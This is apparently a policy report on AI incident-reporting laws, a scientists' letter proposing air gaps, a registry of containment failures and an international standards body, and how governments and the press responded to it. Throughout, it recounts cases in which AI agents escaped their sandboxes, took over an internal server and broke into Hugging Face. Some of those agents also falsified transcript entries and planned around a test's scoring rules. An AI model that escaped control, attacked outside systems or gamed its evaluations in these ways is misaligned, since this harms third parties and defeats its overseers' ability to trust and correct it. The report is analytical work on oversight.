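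The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) summarise the definition in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* as an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a violation of fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days for these reports. OpenAI has signed the code, but Meta has not.

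| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
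| Publication | No duty to publish reports | Anonymised annual summary from January 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from January 2028 |

Both state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. SB 53 allows California officials to share reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies (CounselStack), but these reports may omit anything a company calls a trade secret (CalMatters, 2025). The annual summaries may also reveal little if only one or two companies have reported incidents, because the office has to conceal their identities.

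The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts these rules with California's data breach law, which requires a hacked company to disclose that it has lost people's data. So if an AI agent breaks into a company, that company may have to tell the public even though the agent's developer does not.

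### Did the break-in at Hugging Face count?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He was clearly right as far as death, injury and catastrophic damage are concerned. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody supervised and evaded their developer's control, but nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

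It is less clear whether the clause on deception applies. Some of the agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts to fool the scoring program. KQED says that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Whether the false entries showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe is harder to judge. Most of them were small trials, so the state would probably still say no. But Snow gave his answer 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so he may not have known about the falsified entries.

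In the EU, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends partly on which model did the damage. The AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. According to OpenAI, those agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. It is debatable whether this was serious harm to property or violated anyone's fundamental rights. The code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches suggests that its drafters expected companies to report attacks of this kind, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition of a serious incident. The case supports Gomez and colleagues' warning that companies will struggle to apply such legal categories under time pressure.

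### When the deadline would have started

If the events had been reportable, the due date would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" them. The table shows all three deadlines for each of four plausible discovery dates, although the New York law was not yet in force.

| Start | What people at OpenAI knew | New York, 72 hours | EU code, 5 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using a message board and had internet access against the rules | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
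| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were scanning the internal network | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package server | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | The agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Under California's deadline, a report would have been due before then only if the deadline had been counted from the sighting in late May. The shorter deadlines would have required a report before the break-in even if counted from the response on 5 July.

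The right starting date for the break-in is 20 July, because OpenAI could not have discovered the attack before it happened. The earlier dates belong to separate events, in which agents got out of their sandbox or took over OpenAI's own equipment without causing any known serious harm to outsiders. Safety specialists call such events near misses. Reporting them might have prevented the attack, but Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules anywhere that require such reports.

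The laws' wording also affects how much a company gains from poor internal communication. In California, OpenAI could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until the leaders who handled the July response learned about the message board. That argument would be weaker in New York, where the 72 hours can also start when a developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

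Three days is enough time for a first report, because New York requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. On 23 July, three days after OpenAI made the connection, its president Greg Brockman avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI could still have supplied everything New York requires and amended it later. It had already gone public on 21 July, ahead of every deadline. A legal duty would have mattered more for Google, which waited about seven weeks, although its report would have stayed confidential under either state law.

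In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. OpenAI wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and expose confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the earlier takeover of OpenAI's own package server. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and an ordinary bill passed then would not take effect until January 2027.

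### What the scientists' registry leaves open

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines how nine safety-critical American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, report incidents. It describes the design of a reporting system in seven dimensions, and the scientists have yet to specify much of their proposed registry along these dimensions.

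| Dimension | What the scientists propose | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Both learning and accountability | Which has priority when they conflict |
| Who reports and who receives | Reports go to an international body | Whether the developer, the tester or the victim must report |
| Type of incident | Security incidents involving containment failure | Whether an escape without a break-in counts |
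| Level of harm | Not specified | The threshold, and whether to include near misses |
| Enforcement | Compulsory | The penalty, and who imposes it |
| Anonymity | Not specified | Whether the public version names companies or staff |
| Action after a report | Record, track and eventually publish | Who verifies reports, and how long they stay confidential |

The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* says that transparency serves "both learning and accountability purposes". Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare. People report their own mistakes more freely when they don't expect punishment, but accountability requires a regulator who can punish them. Industries that want both often run a separate system for each.

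The reporting threshold needs at least as much care. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If containment failures follow a similar pattern, a registry limited to incidents that caused serious harm would miss most of the useful evidence. But a registry that accepted every minor breach of the rules could receive tens of thousands of reports, judging by the number of episodes that companies were investigating in September. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses.

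This division would probably not have been enough in OpenAI's case, since reporting the late May sighting would have been voluntary. A better threshold would depend on what the agent did. Developers could be required to report whenever an agent gains network access it was not supposed to have, or interacts with an outsider's system without permission. An engineer can check both from the logs without estimating the damage.

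Gomez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a more serious question, when a national incident needs an international response. They reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria, including how severe the harm is, whether it could spread across borders and whether it is reversible. When they applied the criteria to ten real incidents, five needed an international response, two needed an alert and three needed neither. They also found that rules fail when they require confirmed harm, because the developer who sees the danger first usually cannot see what happens to the victims. They therefore want an immediate trigger for some events, such as an AI system evading its developer's control.

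OpenAI's agents would have met that condition. Whether Anthropic's models did is less clear, since they used a connection that people had left open. But Gomez and colleagues also recommend looking for groups of smaller incidents with a shared cause, such as common infrastructure, and the break-ins from Irregular's test environments are a good example. Irregular could warn its other customers once Anthropic had told it about the problem. If several developers had the same weakness but no common supplier, people might notice it only through a central registry.

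Vague definitions also make a reporting duty easy to evade. Wei and Heim describe American carmakers that avoided handing over documents on safety defects by denying that the problems were defects or related to safety. One carmaker later recalled cars over the problems it had disputed. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then did not disclose breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. After states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The term "containment failure" could cause similar disputes, since a company might claim that its agent had never been confined.

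Somebody also has to check the reports. Anthropic's first account of its incidents was sincere but too favourable, and a registry that only stored companies' statements would have recorded it as fact. The outside investigation at OpenAI was much better than a company's own statement, but Mission Local notes that the investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess the company's safeguards or response. The registry's staff would need access to logs and the right to choose their own questions.

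### What aviation reporting has achieved

Specialists most often suggest the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1975, as the model for AI. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff voluntarily report hazards and mistakes to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. By 2023 the system had received more than two million reports, or roughly 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim credit it with uncovering hazards that no other source had revealed.

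The regulator separately requires airlines to report certain accidents and collisions, and the independent National Transportation Safety Board investigates them. Aviation therefore has different channels for learning and accountability.

The confidential system failed when it was copied for the railways. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined that version, which NASA also runs, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely, already share little about their models, and have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. This is a good argument for making reporting compulsory for AI developers. Manufacturers of medical devices must report malfunctions, and they submit about 90% of the reports in the American regulator's main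 database.

There is also some evidence that compulsory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. This was probably because companies took more care. AI developers might plausibly do the same, but only if they expected someone to find out when they failed to report.

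### Would public reports help attackers or discourage honesty?

Anyone who reads a detailed account of an escape can learn which flaws worked. Software companies already deal with this by repairing a flaw before they publish it. OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of its package server software, about one of the flaws on 6 July and published its technical report 51 days later, on 26 August. But Ben Colman, the head of a deepfake detection company, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that when companies hide security failures, only the attackers know about them.

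Delaying publication works less well when the weakness is in the model itself. Wei and Heim note that developers cannot fix a model's unsafe tendencies as easily as a software flaw, so a company allowed to wait for a complete fix might never publish. The scientists' "eventually" therefore needs a time limit. A registry could publish the facts within a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and withhold only the technical details of unfixed flaws.

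Legal exposure is a harder problem. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that reports could lead to lawsuits and that sweeping requirements might produce little useful information. He would prefer to focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. A registry of break-ins by hacking models nearly fits that description, so his concern about useless data applies more to general AI incident databases, but his concern about lawsuits still stands. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear litigation may also keep fewer records, which would leave investigators with less evidence than they have now.

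Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society replied that reporting lowers the legal risk, because a company that has learned from earlier incidents can show a court that it acted reasonably. That may reassure a careful company, but it won't reassure one whose report would reveal that staff had ignored a warning. Other companies could learn the most from reports of that kind.

Lawmakers could stop courts from using a company's report as evidence, but leave victims free to sue over the break-in and demand the original logs. Requiring companies to keep those logs would prevent them from destroying the evidence.

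Individuals also need protection, since they often see a problem before their employer admits it. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI companies, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that outside testers get no protection from retaliation. A testing company such as Irregular could therefore lose a customer by reporting that customer's model. A confidential reporting channel like aviation's would help both employees and outside testers. With such a channel, a member of the OpenAI team that saw the message board in late May could have reported it without first persuading the company's leaders that it mattered.

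## The proposed international body for containment standards

The scientists want an international body to run a public registry and write standards for containing AI models that have some access to the outside world. Writing the standards is the harder job. No such body exists, but Canada has proposed one with similar duties. About 20 countries want to explore the idea, though neither the United States nor China is among them.

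### Why connected models are harder to write standards for

An air gap depends on wiring, storage devices and staff, so an inspector who finds no route out of a machine can approve it without knowing which model runs there. Once a model has a connection, the risk also depends on how the model uses it. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* therefore calls for balancing the actions a model may take against how well developers can predict its behaviour. The new body would have to turn this balance into something engineers can measure.

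The body could begin by ranking actions by the damage they could do. Reading pages from an approved list would rank low, sending messages to strangers higher, and running programs on outside computers higher still. For each level, the standard would set the maximum acceptable rate at which a model exceeds its limits. AI developers have not agreed on such a scale.

Measuring very low break-in rates takes a lot of testing. Anthropic's first review found about one break-in for every 23,500 runs of its hacking tests, a rate that would still produce more than 40 break-ins in a million runs. As a statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate after *n* trials without a failure could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A tester would therefore need roughly 70,000 runs without a break-in to show that a new model does better than Anthropic's did, and a single run can last more than a day.

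The result would also apply only to the conditions of the test, because a model's tendency to break in depends heavily on the instructions and software around it, as OpenAI found. A certificate would have to cover the model, its tools and its instructions, and testers might have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed one of them. An air gap doesn't need new approval each time a company installs a new model behind it.

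Procedures are easier to standardise. The body could require developers to check a sandbox's isolation before each test, put at least two independent barriers between an agent and the internet, and show that they can stop a run within a fixed time. Anthropic and OpenAI already have similar rules that could serve as a first draft. The isolation check alone would probably have prevented the break-ins from Irregular's test environments. Specialists could probably agree on a procedural standard much sooner, though it would not settle how far to trust a particular model.

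Models might also learn the contents of any published standard, because developers train them on so much public text. OpenAI's agents had read the paper on the test they were taking and planned around its scoring rules. The standard should therefore rely on barriers that work even when the agent knows about them.

### What powers the body could have

An international body could set standards, collect reports, inspect companies or license their models. The scientists ask only for the first two, although headlines referred to a regulator. Inspections would require governments to let foreign experts into data centres they regard as strategic. A licensing body could block products worth billions of dollars. Governments would give up much less control by agreeing to standards, which bind nobody until a law, a contract or a customer requires them.

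The scientists want the body to collect compulsory reports, but an international body cannot fine a Californian company on its own authority. Governments would have to pass reporting laws or sign a treaty. The laws in the European Union, California and New York could provide some of this reporting if legislators widened them and let the authorities pass reports to the body. The body would depend on governments to enforce reporting and, without a right to inspect, on the companies' own accounts of what their models had done.

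### Canada's technology stability board

The closest official proposal predates the letter. In mid-September, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it would make sense to have a global "technology stability" body similar to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation. According to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), his AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September and the proposed body with G7 ministers on 22 September.

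Accounts of the board's role differ. The Canadian Press reported that it would evaluate models before their release. The technology site BetaKit wrote that it would regulate testing, evaluation and release, and would have a way of reporting incidents. A board that regulated release could keep a product off the market rather than only give an opinion on it. That power would go well beyond what the scientists requested. Neither account mentions containment standards, although a board that regulated testing would presumably need some.

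Canada has been hesitant about leading the effort. When reporters asked Solomon on 23 September whether it was leading, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and to a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). On 3 December he was still telling reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). More than ten weeks after the G7 talks, Canada does not appear to have published a founding text or a member list.

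Carney also signed a joint statement at the UN General Assembly in September. The signatories, who included the leaders of Finland, Norway, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, wrote that UN members should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross certain capability thresholds. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) quotes them as saying that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and into real-world systems, which was their reason for the proposal. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders also urged mandatory safety testing and shared incident reporting. A statement by heads of government carries more weight than one minister's idea, but this one does not commit anyone to creating the institution.

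| Power | The scientists' letter | September joint statement | Canada's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Yes, for containment and alignment | Yes | Not spelled out |
| Collecting reports | Yes, compulsory | Shared reporting, but not clearly by the new institution | Yes |
| Inspecting or testing | No | It would "enable verification" | Yes, before release |
| Licensing | No | No; states would meet when a model crosses a threshold | Unclear |

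### Two existing institutions

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis, as the successor to a weaker forum. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. It cannot compel its members to act, because its charter creates no legal obligations. Members promise to follow agreed standards and let other members review their progress, and national regulators enforce the standards.

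This can still have a considerable effect. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, describes how the system scores the world's largest banks. Banks that score above a threshold face closer supervision and must hold more capital. An AI board could similarly score models for hacking ability, and national regulators could then require stricter containment for models above a certain score.

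The FSB is an odd model for the board that Solomon described, because it does not test banks' products before they go on sale. A board that copied it would have to leave the testing of models to national institutes. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

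The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has stronger powers, but they apply unevenly across countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let its inspectors verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to make bombs. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to open to inspection. If the agency finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where those five powers hold vetoes. An AI inspectorate built this way would be weakest in the United States and China, which have the leading AI developers.

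In reactor safety, which is closer to the containment of AI models, the IAEA has much less power. Its safety standards do not bind governments that run their own reactors. But a 1986 convention requires its members to notify other countries of any nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. This is probably the best precedent for requiring reports of containment failures. It covers only accidents that have already happened, so a similar AI treaty would miss early warnings like those OpenAI had in May and June.

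### Whether a crisis has to come first

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments rarely create institutions like these through foresight. A crisis makes inaction look worse than cooperation and briefly weakens the people who would normally block an agreement. Governments agreed on the notification convention five months after the Chernobyl disaster, although Cold War tensions had previously hindered an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues add that a crisis helps most when suitable institutions already exist. The IAEA was almost 30 years old by then and gave the negotiators somewhere to meet.

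A crisis can help bring about international cooperation, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953, and it began work in 1957 without any reactor disaster to prompt it. Fear of nuclear weapons and the wish to share civilian technology were enough. During the Covid pandemic, governments mostly acted separately, even though the World Health Organization already existed and the official death toll passed seven million.

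The summer's few break-ins at technology companies were probably too small to lead to an international body by themselves. The closest comparison in the Chatham House paper is WannaCry, malicious software that locked up more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared plan. The attack on Hugging Face did far less known damage than WannaCry.

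However, the problem is narrow, which may help. Wilkinson and colleagues think technical crises in particular sectors are easier to coordinate on than broad disruption, because governments are more willing to defer to specialists. The researchers recommend drafting agreements before a crisis so that governments have a text ready. Containment specialists could likewise draft a list of required procedures and a reporting form, even if no government is ready to adopt them yet.

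### The security institutes and access to American models

National institutes have much of the expertise such a body would need. Britain founded the first in 2023 and promised it £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. The United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore and others followed. In November 2024 ten members, counting the European Union as one, formed an international network. They compare testing methods and have run joint exercises, including one on agents. China was not a founding member, and the network has no authority over companies.

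Other parts of the proposed body exist in an early form. dig.watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a discussion held in New Delhi in February. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, said there that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports under a G7 code of conduct for AI developers. These reports mainly describe how companies manage risks, so they cannot replace a record of failures. But the participants saw sharing information on failures and near misses as the next stage, which could eventually lead to an international incident response centre. South-East Asian countries have set up their own AI safety network.

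The institutes depend on access that others can withdraw. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* reports that the Trump administration blocked Britain's AI Security Institute from early access to American models until Sunday 11 October, two days before the scientists published their letter. Reuters gave no reason for the change, and the timing is not evidence that the letter played a part.

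If the US government can shut out a close ally with some of the world's best testers, an international body with Chinese members could hardly count on seeing unreleased American models. Canada's board would need that access to evaluate models before release. Setting standards and recording failures would not require it, which is a good argument for the scientists' narrower version.

The British institute would also need to follow the new standards, because its own test with open internet access exposed outsiders to agents that went beyond their limits. A standards body that relied on the institute for advice would be depending on one of the organisations it was meant to oversee.

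### The United States, China and the question of enforcement

On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. A day later, the heads of two of the largest American developers asked the UN Security Council for international measures to govern it. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common international standards and rapid incident reporting, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted ways for states to verify what frontier models can do. The companies' support makes technical cooperation easier, but they can't join a treaty on their country's behalf.

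The Trump administration accepts some control over AI companies, as it showed in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its industry when it can regulate at home, and events since then support their argument. Washington might still accept a body that only published standards and left each government to apply them, since the United States already belongs to the Financial Stability Board on those terms.

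According to the same paper, China mainly objects to letting outsiders examine confidential weights and training processes. Checks on containment would require less such access than checks on a model's abilities, because an inspector can test a network connection without seeing the weights. Investigating a serious failure would be harder, since the cause may lie in how the developer trained the model. China may also prefer its own organisation. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

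Standards also take time. The European Commission asked for technical standards to accompany the EU AI Act in 2023, and the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, told the New Delhi meeting that before the very large Airbus A380 could fly routinely, specialists had to test how far behind it other aircraft must stay to avoid its turbulence. Aviation authorities began with a cautious distance and shortened it as evidence came in, much as the scientists want to begin with an air gap and relax it later.

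The A380 stayed the same size while the specialists worked, but the length of hacking task that AI models can manage would grow more than thirtyfold in two years if the trend that the AI Security Institute measured up to February 2026 continued. A standard for connected models would therefore need frequent revision, which is easier for a small technical committee than for a treaty conference.

The countries behind the September statement could start without the two leading powers. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) names the absence of both as the main doubt about the initiative. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued in New Delhi that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries. That is true, but these countries would have to use their power together. Wilkinson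 and colleagues find that many of them care more about access to AI than about regulating it.

A smaller group could probably publish standards and keep a record of voluntary reports. All the developers that disclosed break-ins in the summer are American, so only American law, or the laws of countries where they sell their products, could make reporting compulsory. The EU can already fine American companies that break the AI Act. If European regulators adopted the new body's standards, American developers would have a reason to follow them even if the United States never joined the body.

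## How governments, companies and the press responded

On the day the letter appeared, none of the main news agency reports quoted a response from a government or company. Reuters, The Canadian Press and Agence France-Presse (AFP), whose story appeared in Noovo Info's *IA* (2026), gave official positions only as background. Officials had taken those positions days or weeks earlier, but a quick reader could mistake them for responses to the letter.

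### Governments

The Canadian Press report, which BNN Bloomberg carried, ended with a plan from Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. In September, before the letter appeared, Solomon had said that he had discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. Nichols wrote that the scientists' solution "may already be in the works". That was optimistic, since the board still seemed to be at the planning stage in early December. Solomon does not appear to have commented on the letter itself, but several signatories already work with the Canadian government, so ministers can hear the case for it without a formal exchange.

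On Friday 9 October, four days before the letter, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. According to Punto Informatico's *Oltre 400 scienziati chiedono la supervisione dell'AI*, she said the Act covers a model's whole development cycle. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market, which may well have covered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Her view that the existing law is sufficient also gives her little reason to support a new international body.

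The European Commission had already sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in late August, asking about their safety and security measures, Punto Informatico reports. It later asked about transparency and copyright. The Commission can use such requests to learn about containment without waiting for a new institution. As described, though, they cover the companies' safeguards, not the record of each failure that the scientists want.

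President Trump had also said repeatedly before the letter that he did not intend to slow AI development through legislation. Noovo Info describes the September White House accord as a substitute for the regulation his administration wants to avoid. The administration lifted its block on early model access for Britain's AI Security Institute two days before the letter was published, so that was not a response to it.

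That decision is also the only British news in Reuters' report, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. None of the three agencies' reports mentions China. It is unclear whether officials in Brussels, Washington, London or Beijing have since answered the scientists.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta

A news search found no reply to the letter from any of the four companies whose models had broken into outside systems. The scientists had named no company, which made it easier to stay silent. The companies may also have had commercial reasons, since endorsing an air gap for models in "deployment" would have raised questions about their online products, and rejecting it would have been awkward so soon after they promised the White House in September to keep their models from hacking anyone.

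The AI companies' closest earlier statement is OpenAI's August letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The German broadcaster DW lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cisco, IBM, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among the signatories. The signatories warned that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, and that hospitals and water treatment plants were at risk.

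Three of the developers had made a similar forecast about critical infrastructure seven weeks earlier, so the scientists' forecast is less of an outsider's view than it seems. But the companies were writing about attacks in general as models around the world improve, while the scientists were writing about models that escape from the organisations running them, so their remedies differ. DW reports that the companies wanted businesses to tighten their own security, AI developers to build new security and monitoring tools, and governments to provide money. Some of the companies that signed sell security products and would benefit from this spending, whereas an air gap would mostly cost AI developers money.

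Punto Informatico also names Microsoft's Satya Nadella among several chief executives who had said it was urgent to monitor how models behave. Monitoring is easier for a company to accept than disconnection because it leaves the product online.

### How the news spread

News agencies in several countries covered the letter, and most of the reports appeared on 13 and 14 October. Journalists had probably received the text in advance. The Canadian Press report was on paNOW, a local news site in Prince Albert, Saskatchewan, at 6 a.m. Toronto time. AFP's report was online within the hour, and The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, had published its own story by 7:41 a.m. AFP counted about 225 scientists from 21 countries, just over half of the final list, so it was probably working from an early version.

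What readers learned depended on which news agency their outlet used. The Canadian Press quoted several of the scientists' sentences and added local names. AFP reported both explanations for the break-ins, poor security and unpredictable models, though it wrote that the new body would publish only the most significant incidents. Reuters focused on policy and covered the letter alongside the White House accord and the AI Act. Some outlets relied on the agencies even for quotations from the letter, although it is short and public. Landymore, writing for the American site Futurism, took a sentence from BNN Bloomberg.

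Punto Informatico worked from the letter itself, counted 12 Italians among the signatories and translated all three recommendations. But it translated the demand that incidents be "eventually made public" as *eventualmente resi pubblici*, which in Italian means that they might be made public.

Several reports also obscured how many of the signatories are computer security researchers. Reuters mentioned only AI researchers, and *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, from the news agency dpa-AFX, described all of the more than 400 signatories as AI pioneers. Readers of either report could reasonably have taken the letter for another warning from the AI field. AFP mentioned both AI and computer security researchers.

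### What the headlines stressed

Headlines focused on either the scientists' demands or the forecast of more AI hacking incidents. In Greece, the headline of Amprazis's *Συναγερμός από 400 κορυφαίους επιστήμονες* (2026) featured an international "brake" on powerful AI, which goes well beyond what the scientists asked for. The Quebec local news site L'Écho de Laval ran *D'autres incidents de piratage liés à l'IA sont à prévoir* (2026), whose headline is almost the same as that of the Canadian Press report. The French version omits "more damaging" and the condition "unless changes are made", which turns a conditional warning into a plain prediction. The French technology site Developpez.com put both main demands in the title of *Deux « parrains de l'IA » et plus de 400 scientifiques*.

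| Emphasis of the headline | Reports |
|---|---|
| An international body, regulator or oversight | *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*; Nichols; The News International; Punto Informatico; Amprazis |
| Disconnection from the internet | Landymore; *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* |
| Both | *Deux « parrains de l'IA » et plus de 400 scientifiques* |
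| The danger of further incidents | BNN Bloomberg; L'Écho de Laval; Noovo Info |
| Stronger containment or controls in general | Europa Press; Kervin |

These 13 reports are not a systematic sample, but their headlines gave more prominence to the demand for international oversight, which will take years to meet, than to the demand for disconnection, which companies could act on at once. Six mention oversight and only three mention disconnection. None mentions better alignment or the duty to report containment failures, although reporting is the only thing the scientists say organisations "must" do. Nichols and Reuters do mention publication of the incidents in the line below the headline.

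Some outlets also presented the letter alongside much larger fears. BNN Bloomberg ran the Canadian Press text with a video in which an analyst discussed warnings that "AI will kill us all or take over the internet within months". Developpez.com opened its article with self-improving models and an incident in which false information from an AI system had supposedly almost started a war between the United States and China. The scientists mention neither extinction nor war. A reader who finds such scenarios far-fetched might dismiss a fairly modest proposal about network connections because it appeared alongside them.

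### Comment from researchers

The early coverage contains very little independent judgement of the proposals. Reuters, The Canadian Press and AFP quoted no specialist who had read and assessed the letter. Nichols interviewed only David Lie, who helped draft it. Landymore was clearly sympathetic, under the line "A breath of reasonable air", but is a journalist. The expert support on record therefore comes from the signatories. Their signatures show considerable support for better containment in general, but are weaker evidence of agreement on details such as the meaning of "deploying", which an outside reviewer would probably have questioned.

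Reuters cited Yann LeCun's view, set out before the letter appeared, that the incidents were mainly engineering failures. Johnson (2026) had also reported on 17 September, in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, that cybersecurity experts were pushing back against "AI doomer" narratives. These experts believed that language models carry real risks, but that people can test and largely control them with well-established security measures and policy choices.

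This conflicts with the letter less than the headline suggests. Disconnecting a dangerous system is one of the oldest security measures, so these experts could easily accept the first recommendation. They would have more reason to object to the forecast of far greater damage. They might also doubt that containment needs a new international body if companies only have to apply existing methods. The summer's incidents partly support this doubt, since blocking an open connection would have prevented most of the break-ins. But the companies had known about these methods for years without applying them, and a common standard could help with that.

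### What can be traced to the letter by December

Several developments match what the scientists wanted, but all began earlier. OpenAI's offline training and Solomon's board both date from September, and Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations before the letter appeared.

On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines that implement the September accord. The deadlines were the most concrete American measure of the autumn, and they included none of the scientists' three recommendations: an air gap, a register of containment failures and an international body.

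It is unclear whether any hearing, bill or company policy has cited the letter. A citation would be much better evidence of influence than timing, because the summer's break-ins had already pushed companies and governments towards similar measures. Of the letter's demands, a compulsory international record of containment failures would be the easiest to recognise in a later text, since the existing reporting laws and the accord contain nothing like it.
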